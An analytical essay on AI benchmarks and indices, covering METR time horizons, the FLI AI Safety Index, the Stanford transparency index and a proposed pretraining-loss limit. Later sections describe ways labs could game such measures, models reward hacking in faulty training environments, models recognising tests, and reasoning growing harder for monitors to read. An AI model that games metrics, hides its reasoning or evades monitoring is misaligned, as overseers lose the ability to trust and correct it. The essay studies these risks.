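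Much of the coverage has been more careful. Lee explained the 5-to-66-hour interval at length, and the *MIT Technology Review* article in November prominently reported the weak results on judgement. METR's choice of a familiar unit, hours, may be partly responsible for the misreadings. Readers feel sure they know what "12 hours" means, even if they have no idea what 150 on the Epoch index means.

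### Forecasts, investors and policy

The chart's influence on forecasters is easy to document because they record their predictions and explain why they change them. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, is a good example, although she now works at METR. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative, though she warned readers not to take the 12-hour estimate literally.

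The chart is precise enough to check forecasts against, and its results have lowered expectations too. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility, and he concluded from GPT-5's result that progress was only somewhat faster than before. A commenter under tdo's post took the same result as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. By the commenter's reading, one of the scenario's curves reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, and GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes.

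Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. By November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* had brought its forecasts forward, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. METR had studied this speedup at Anthropic, so its work still mattered to the forecast, but the time-horizon chart was no longer the main evidence.

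The evidence on investors mostly shows that they pay attention to the chart. The Star describes them studying it with "Talmudic intensity", and Nguyen and Fithian presume that it has convinced many people of AI's future returns. Neither source identifies an investment that someone made because of the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea became front-page news in the summer of 2026. They make this claim in their introduction and did not test it, but it is reasonable evidence that advocates found the chart useful. Bengio had been warning about AI for years before METR published the chart, so it may have helped him illustrate his view more than it changed his mind.

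The British government's AI Security Institute also uses METR's method for the cyber trend line in its report, which shapes what officials see when they ask how fast AI is advancing. But this use doesn't make a rule or a budget depend on the number, and that kind of dependence is what made *Doing Business* worth lobbying over.

### Whether labs train for the chart

OpenAI uses METR's tasks as a point of reference. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. So METR has probably influenced what at least one lab measures and publishes, though it is much harder to establish whether it has influenced what labs train.

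A lab could deliberately raise its models' time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's early results depended on very few tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, with only 14 between roughly one and four hours. Many were cybersecurity contests, and METR had published descriptions of the tasks. A developer that trained on similar contests could gain a longer horizon without improving much at other long tasks. The post offers no evidence that any lab did this. METR has since enlarged its task set, keeps some tasks private and checks suspicious runs by hand.

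Labs would have had good reasons to train for such tasks even if the chart had never existed. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from whether it succeeded. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI found that the speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in those two areas, which labs had explicitly targeted. Businesses also pay for models that can finish long programming jobs.

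The timing supports this explanation. Epoch dates the acceleration in its own index to April 2024 and the one in METR's horizons to October 2024. METR did not publish the chart until March 2025, five months after the later of these dates, so the chart can't have caused either acceleration. Horizons grew faster still in 2025, and publicity might account for some of that, but every lab knew about the chart, so there is no comparison group.

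Weak results on judgement don't settle the question either. A lab optimizing for METR's old chart would neglect judgement, but so would one that trained on whatever it could check automatically. A better test would give models new software tasks that are the same kind as METR's old ones and take humans just as long. If labs had tuned their models to the old tasks, success rates should be noticeably lower on the new ones.

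## The AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index grade AI companies, whereas benchmarks and time horizons describe their models. The grades cover questions such as whether staff can safely report a danger and whether outsiders can find out what went into a model. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of the first index since December 2024, and researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published three rounds of the second since October 2023. The repeated rounds give some evidence of whether companies change in response.

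### How reviewers produce a grade

For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The evidence included public documents and five companies' answers to a survey of about 35 questions. The institute could not verify what companies said about themselves, so it assumed their official reports were true. It took some indicators from other dashboards, including the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, and used Arena's leaderboard to help decide which companies to grade.

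Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute described what each letter should mean but set no weights for the evidence within a domain, so in governance one reviewer might care most about a company's legal structure and another about how it treats whistleblowers. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4 for an A, 2 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

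Discretionary weights make the index harder to game than the *U.S. News* law school rankings, because a company can't calculate which indicator would earn it the most points. The weights also make the index harder to check. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between As and Fs.

Converting the average scores back into letter grades magnifies small differences. OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026, and it fell from a C+ to a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. If one of the seven reviewers had marked a company one step lower in every domain, its score would have dropped by 0.04, more than OpenAI's drop of 0.03. Two reviewers also left and one joined between those editions. The July report lists OpenAI's grade as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text above it.

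### Four editions compared

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
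| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

For the six companies in all four editions, the average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then to 1.74, before falling to 1.63. The early rise is hard to interpret because the institute redesigned the indicators after the first edition and only five of the original seven reviewers stayed on.

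The last two editions are easier to compare because they share 35 indicators. The two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain. They can't explain xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh, because xAI already had an F in that domain. Its grades dropped from a D to an F in governance and from a C to a D in information sharing.

DeepSeek's grade went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese regulation requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Some of the swing may therefore reflect how much credit reviewers give a company for obeying the law, which can vary as the panel changes.

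### What companies did after the grades came out

Companies have become more willing to answer the institute's survey. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reports that only xAI and Zhipu AI answered in the first round. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. By July 2026 all four had answered. In December 2025 the institute had advised Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did so in the next round. No law requires this, so the index almost certainly caused it. The institute had also made answering easier by cutting the survey from 85 questions to about 35. But xAI, which had answered in all three earlier rounds, stopped answering.

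Whistleblowing policies offer better evidence of a change inside a company. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full policy, and it had done so after news reports about its restrictive non-disparagement terms. The Future of Life Institute listed ways to raise scores "with relatively modest effort", and advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full policies. By December Anthropic had promised a public version, and by the following July it had published one. The index probably contributed, but Anthropic had another reason to act, because California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that also protects whistleblowers, took effect in January 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta shared some details without publishing a full policy, and xAI still had no public policy.

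The index probably deserves less credit for safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will handle severe risks. Three of six companies had one in December 2024, and five of nine had one in July 2026. But all five had pledged to publish a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, seven months before the index gave its first grades. The institute itself links the latest updates to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

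One way to separate the index's effect from the law's is to look at costly safety work that the index rewards and the law does not clearly require. Human uplift trials, which test whether people do better at a harmful task with a model's help than without it, are a good example. The 2024 edition described a biology trial by Anthropic with 30 participants and a hacking trial by Meta with 62 volunteers. Every edition has included an indicator for such trials, yet in July 2026 the institute found that none of the nine companies had run one on the flagship model it assessed.

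By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their more demanding commitments to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic's February 2026 policy replaced a pledge to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. One reviewer wrote that the companies' retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

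Someone who followed only the grades would have missed the lost pledge, the change that the panel found most troubling. Anthropic's overall score changed by 0.01, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-. Reviewers credited its framework with detailed thresholds and outside reviews of its risk reports, and those strengths probably offset the lost pledge. Averages have the same weakness when they let a model's honesty make up for its help with biological weapons.

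So far companies have responded mostly where it was easy, as polluting firms did to KLD's ratings. Answering a survey takes some staff time, while a company that pauses could lose its lead. Of the two companies graded lowest in 2024, Meta has improved in every edition since, and xAI is now below where it started. With so few companies, it is unclear whether a bad grade usually leads to improvement.

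### Marks for agreeing with the publisher

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and some of its indicators reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with it. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether the company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter from the institute that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that companies can do it safely. A third covers lobbying. In the grading guide for information sharing, companies that advocate stronger safety standards get an A, and those whose messaging undermines safety regulation get an F.

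These indicators do capture some real conduct. If a company promises caution in public and then lobbies against the laws that would enforce it, the lobbying is evidence of how seriously it takes the promise. Survey answers can also reveal facts that a company had little reason to advertise. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in its answers that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The institute also argues that signing the statement publicly commits a company to restraint.

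On the other hand, a company might test its models carefully and still oppose a ban because it thinks a ban would fail. A company can also agree with the institute and do little about it. Z.ai's chief executive, for example, signed the statement, but the company has no published safety framework and got an F for existential safety. No other company's leadership signed, although a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did.

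The survey and the statement have little influence on the top of the ranking. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if they weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the total, and full marks instead of none would add 0.13 points. That would have lifted xAI from an F to a D- in July 2026, but it could not have changed the order of the top four, where the smallest gap is 0.27. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which neither answered the survey nor signed the statement, so the order of those two could easily depend on these indicators.

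The 2024 edition allows a more direct check because it gives each domain's score to two decimal places. That year's transparency domain covered lobbying and what company leaders said about catastrophic risk, and it penalised companies that ignored the survey. xAI got half of its total from this domain, where reviewers praised its support for SB 1047, an earlier Californian safety bill. xAI's survey answers did not describe a mature safety programme; asked about an internal audit team, it replied, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". Without the transparency domain, xAI would have fallen from fifth place to last, behind Meta, and the other companies would have kept their order.

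Including existential safety is a larger judgement, since it makes up a sixth of the grade. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. Mistral, whose chief executive has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", got an F in this domain. Readers who think superintelligence is a serious danger will find that fair, because Mistral has no plan for it, but others may feel that Mistral lost marks for its opinions. Removing the domain from the 2024 scores, however, leaves all six companies in the same order.

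The institute also chooses the reviewers, one of whom leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel with other views might well have given different grades, especially for lobbying. But Mistral and xAI also came near the bottom of Stanford's transparency index, where scores don't depend on a company's views about AI risk.

### Transparency scores rose and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index checks whether companies disclose 100 kinds of information, such as where they got their training data, how much energy they used, and how they enforce their rules for users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results and compares them with the two earlier rounds.

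| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | New set of 100 |
| Who collected the information | Researchers | Companies | Seven companies, and researchers for the other six |

In the first round, researchers searched public documents, scored each company, and let companies contest their scores. In the second, they asked companies to report on their own practices, and published the reports. Companies used these reports to release new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of those indicators earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, barely above the 2023 figure, and nearly all of the rise came from information that companies released for the index.

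Several companies publicly disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Companies earned other points more easily, for example by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data.

Part of the fall in 2025 came from changes to the index. The researchers added harder questions, including whether a company measures and reports how much its training data overlaps with the benchmarks it uses. No company disclosed this adequately, which makes it difficult for outsiders to rule out training on benchmark questions. The researchers also scored newcomers such as xAI, which got 14.

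But the addition of new companies can't explain why companies from the previous round scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. To distinguish the effect of tougher questions from that of reduced openness, the researchers could publish a second average based only on questions that stayed the same, much as the auditors of *Doing Business* suggested to the World Bank.

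Participation also fell. Mistral and Anthropic had written reports in 2024 but did not in 2025, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves. This may have hurt Mistral badly, but Anthropic lost only 5 points, and Meta lost 29 even though it did submit a report. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they wrote their own reports and worked with the researchers to update their disclosures. A score therefore partly measures how much staff time a company gives to the index.

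Some companies stopped disclosing information they had reported before. AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Each new model needs new disclosures, so a company can easily stop after responding once. AI21 Labs still scored 66 in 2025, up from 25 in 2023, and IBM scored 95, the highest in any round. Disclosure improved at a few companies, but for much of the industry the 2024 rise looks more like a one-time response to a request.

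The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing staff may well ask for this kind of information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Or the developers may just have similar secrets to protect. If Wan and colleagues are right, another round of scores will do little to make the large developers more open unless their customers or the law require it.

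### Headlines and official use

Press coverage has concentrated on the lowest grades. Fortune (2023) summarized the first transparency index as "everyone failed", although the index had no pass mark. Tom's Guide ran the headline *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, but Meta had missed a D- by 0.05 points. According to the headline of Kulp's 2025 article, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI received "some of the worst grades possible on an existential safety index". All three got an F for existential safety, but that was one of six domains, and each had a D overall.

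Axios's July 2026 coverage was more informative because it led with the weakened safety commitments and gave the grades afterwards. It publicized a change that the institute had described in its written findings but that barely showed in its scores.

Low grades also support the institute's case for regulation. In a *Los Angeles Times* story, its president, Max Tegmark, blamed weak safety incentives on a lack of regulation that puts companies in "a race to the bottom". Critics therefore have reason to suspect that the institute prefers low grades, but the outside reviewers assign them.

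Decisions that depended on a grade are harder to document. In its latest report, the institute doesn't thank any regulator, investor or buyer for acting on a grade, though it mentions policymakers, researchers and practitioners "who rely on the Index". A United Nations University blog post repeated the 2024 grades as commentary, not official policy.

The transparency index has a stronger claim to have influenced policy. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the 2023 index into the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and into a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. By the researchers' own account, then, policymakers used the index to decide what companies should disclose, rather than relying on any company's score. This kind of influence may also last longer, because a company can ignore next year's survey more easily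 than a legal duty to disclose.

The Future of Life Institute's 2024 AI Safety Index included the scores from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index as one of its 42 indicators, so a company that filled in a transparency report for Stanford could get credit for it in both indices.

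## The proposal to limit AI development by pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that rival labs agree to hold back at certain levels of pretraining loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and their critics have argued about pretraining loss before any lab has adopted it as a limit, whereas law schools and governments learned how a ranking would change their behaviour only after it was published. A limit also creates the opposite incentive from a ranking, because a lab close to the limit gains by making its model look weaker.

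### How the loss works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on tasks such as coding problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), his reply to Pachocki, that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage.

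Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. For each token in a text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values. The table shows this calculation for two hypothetical models and four tokens of computer code.

| Correct next token | Model A's probability | Model A's loss | Model B's probability | Model B's loss |
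|---|---|---|---|---|
| total | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| / | 25% | 1.39 | 50% | 0.69 |
| count | 80% | 0.22 | 80% | 0.22 |
| (new line) | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| *Average* | | 0.80 | | 0.58 |

Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it is 2.2 for model A and 1.8 for model B. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

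### Pachocki's case for common limits

Pachocki argues that progress in pretraining is the key to understanding progress in AI, because most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. OpenAI has privately tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured that loss on internal code that it keeps out of training.

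overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of OpenAI's and Anthropic's data by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that OpenAI's models give to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with GPT-6.2 Astra, a seemingly modest gain. Yet Pachocki writes that models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is about 2.

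Under the proposal, developers would set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and does not hit a ceiling the way a benchmark does. A lab can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, which might give it some warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet.

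A limit on pretraining loss also avoids a weakness of limits on training compute, the measure lawmakers have mostly used. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. This didn't require any gaming, because training methods had improved enough for a lab to build a leading model below the threshold. A loss limit would account for better pretraining methods, since they lower the loss a model reaches with the same compute.

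*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki names. Losses are hard to compare between labs. A loss does not correspond to any test result that someone could act on, such as whether a model can break into a network. It leaves out progress made after pretraining. And nobody knows how low it can go, because part of any text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's choice of variable name.

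The second difficulty matters a great deal when choosing a limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's curve, which was that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 could be the right place to stop or too late.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, put the idea in more general terms in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggested perplexity as a measure. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying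 that there are no limits.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its best models in September, which OpenAI says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But neither essay names an outside verifier, so as things stand a company would measure its own loss, decide whether it had met the milestone, and move on to the next limit.

### The sharp fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain, writing with Tom Cunningham for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The drop from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and 11 months at the later one. If the later rate continued, OpenAI would get from its unreleased model's 0.732 to the top of Pachocki's window in less than three months.

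The factor of seven calls for caution, because METR's own range runs from about 4 to 10, according to 机器之心, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has not sped up nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a hypothesis that METR offered on 5 December to explain the difference. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a gain in predicting one token may not carry over equally to tasks where the model writes at length. METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

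A second possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman then described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The curve fits this explanation, because the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Averaged over the period since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the early rate. If gw is right, the burst is weak evidence of how fast the loss will fall next.

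The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Newer models train on more code, and OpenAI tests them on code. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it may not have corrected for the fact that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4.

Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published in reply, has no comparable break. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, a fall of about 0.02 a year. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.225, which makes the fall since April about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. That is a smaller change than the sharp downward turn in 2026 described by 机器之心, the site that gives these figures. So far, the sevenfold acceleration has appeared at OpenAI rather than across the industry, and it may partly reflect OpenAI's earlier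 troubles.

### What a limit of 0.90 would have stopped

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses everything models gain from reinforcement learning. He compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which Anthropic built by adapting Epoch's software and adding its own tests. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online reference page *Epoch AI*. Its scores are not comparable with those Epoch publishes.

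The last column of the table applies a hypothetical rule that no lab may train a model with a loss below 0.90.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Under a limit of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | Stopped |

The rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. From GPT-4o to o3, the index score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

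The last row counts in the rule's favour, though. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 27 points above o3, and under the rule OpenAI would have had to build a model that strong on a pretrained model no better than o3's. It might have managed this eventually with more reinforcement learning, but it would probably have taken longer.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap on pretraining loss would slow progress. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the public Epoch index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as overall progress (margin of error 35% to 75%),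 so a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov warns that this may not transfer to closed models or hold under a cap. With a cap, labs would move people and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss would presumably speed up.

### Comparing labs that test on their own code

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own codebase. Claude Opus 5.5 has a loss of 0.243 and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, yet the two models are only one point apart on Anthropic's index. The index comparison isn't quite fair either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

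Code that follows a strict house style is easier to predict than messy code, which could explain some of the gap. Tokenization also affects the average loss per token. If a model's losses on a page of code add up to 80, the average is 0.80 when the developer splits the page into 100 tokens and 1.00 with 80 larger tokens.

Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared test set for all the leading companies. Ivanov's work supports this. Ivanov corrected for tokenization and used text from after every model's training data ended, and the main result hardly changed between code, web text and other material. This consistency also weakens Ord's objection.

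Getting access is harder. Ivanov could download the models, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not share their unreleased ones, so a third party would have to work inside the companies or trust them to run the test. The third party would also need to keep its text secret or replace it regularly, although leaks are less of a worry than usual because a lab that trained on the text would lower its loss and reach the limit sooner.

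### How to make a strong model look weak

Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of gaming. A lab could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on normal text would be infinite.

A less conspicuous version uses ordinary numbers. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in ten million to a type of token that makes up 1% of the test. Each of those tokens now has a loss of 16.1, so together they contribute 0.16 to the average. The reported loss rises to about 0.91, and the model meets a required minimum loss of 0.90 while keeping nearly all of its ability.

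An auditor who read the training code would probably catch this. Kaplan's examples, which 机器之心 reports, are more awkward because each could have an innocent purpose:

- changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining
- adding further objectives alongside next-token prediction
- generating text by a different method, such as diffusion, for which the usual loss is not the natural measure
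- letting the format of the test text drift away from the format of the training text

All of these can worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. A company could do this unintentionally. If two training recipes give equally good products and one keeps the loss above the limit, engineers will choose that one. Larsen and colleagues also doubt that an auditor could always tell what counts as gaming, for example when a lab starts training its models to predict several tokens at once.

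Kaplan argues that a capability index is less open to manipulation than pretraining loss. Nobody buys a model for its pretraining loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making the loss worse. To look weaker on an index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

This overlooks that a lab could stay under the limit more easily by testing its model with a modest setup, reporting the result truthfully, and giving staff and customers a better setup. An index score depends on the tools, instructions and thinking time that a model gets during the test, as the two configurations in Anthropic's own comparison show. A limit based on an index would therefore need rules on testing conditions, just as Arena needed rules on which version of a model a lab could enter.

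### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan's last objection is the most serious, because it applies even if every lab reports its loss honestly. If a rule caps only pretraining, labs will take smaller pretrained models and train them with far more reinforcement learning. They might also add next-token prediction to the later stage, where the cap wouldn't apply. The multitask model predicts this shift towards unmeasured work, but here the unmeasured work may be more dangerous than the measured work.

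Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards. A mistake in one environment's reward can teach a model to pursue high scores, and more training strengthens the habit. 机器之心 reports that faulty environments contributed to some recent alignment incidents.

Kaplan also published results from automated audits of four models that went through the same round of later training. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

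| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. A larger gap in the argument is that all four models went through similar reinforcement learning, so the table can't show what happens when a lab gives a small model much more reinforcement learning. A direct test would train one pretrained model with increasing amounts of it and audit the model at each step.

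OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that a stronger pretrained model may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to monitor. Developers currently monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write before answering. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan concedes much of this, but argues that the monitoring models improve too, and that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped is still the bigger risk. Neither company has published an experiment that compares the two risks.

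### Why some critics still want the limit

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections and add another. If labs are barred from training models below a certain loss but keep discovering better methods, they accumulate unused progress. If someone steals it, a rival could leap ahead. If a company breaks the agreement, or everyone relaxes it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without a limit.

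They favour the proposal anyway. A stock of unused progress does more harm than good only if the later speedup outweighs the time gained first, and labs might lift the limit gradually or never. Nearly every way of slowing AI has the same problem. A lab that moves computing power from capabilities research to safety can move it back, and a lab that delays a release still has the model. They also expect people to notice flagrant gaming and tighten the standard, as U.S. News did when it started counting part-time students.

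They support the limit on the condition that a third party judges compliance, and they would be much keener on a version that also restricted research into better pretraining methods. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. If so, a cap on loss would cause only a short delay unless it quickly led to broader limits. Larsen and colleagues expect that it would, and that a first real standard would do more to encourage additional limits than to crowd them out. The history of compute thresholds is a reason for doubt, since the California and New York laws still use 10²⁶ operations.

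### What labs report about their own research

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track other measures, including a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved humans remain.

Labs had already begun to publish figures of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic released three measures of AI's share of its AI research, its oversight of AI agents and its allocation of computing power. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported the same month that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

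AI's share of research depends on what a company counts. Counting workdays would include the time agents spend redoing one another's failed work, which adds no research, and counting lines of code would reward needlessly long programs. A company that wanted to impress investors could choose a definition that raises the share. If a limit depended on the figure, it could lower the share by logging an agent's work under the name of the employee who started it. Someone with access to the logs could recalculate the share, but would also have to ask researchers which results they could have produced without AI.

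A company can easily inflate its oversight figures by approving actions hastily. Suppose that people or monitoring software review 95% of what its agents do but would catch only one in five of the harmful actions they review. The company can truthfully report 95%, although it would stop only 19% of harmful actions. An outside tester could find the share it stops by planting harmful actions and counting how many the reviewers caught.

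Computing power is the easiest of the three to check in total, because chip purchases and electricity use leave records. It is harder to check how much of it goes to safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also makes the model easier to sell, so a company could count much of its existing computing budget as safety work without changing what anyone does.

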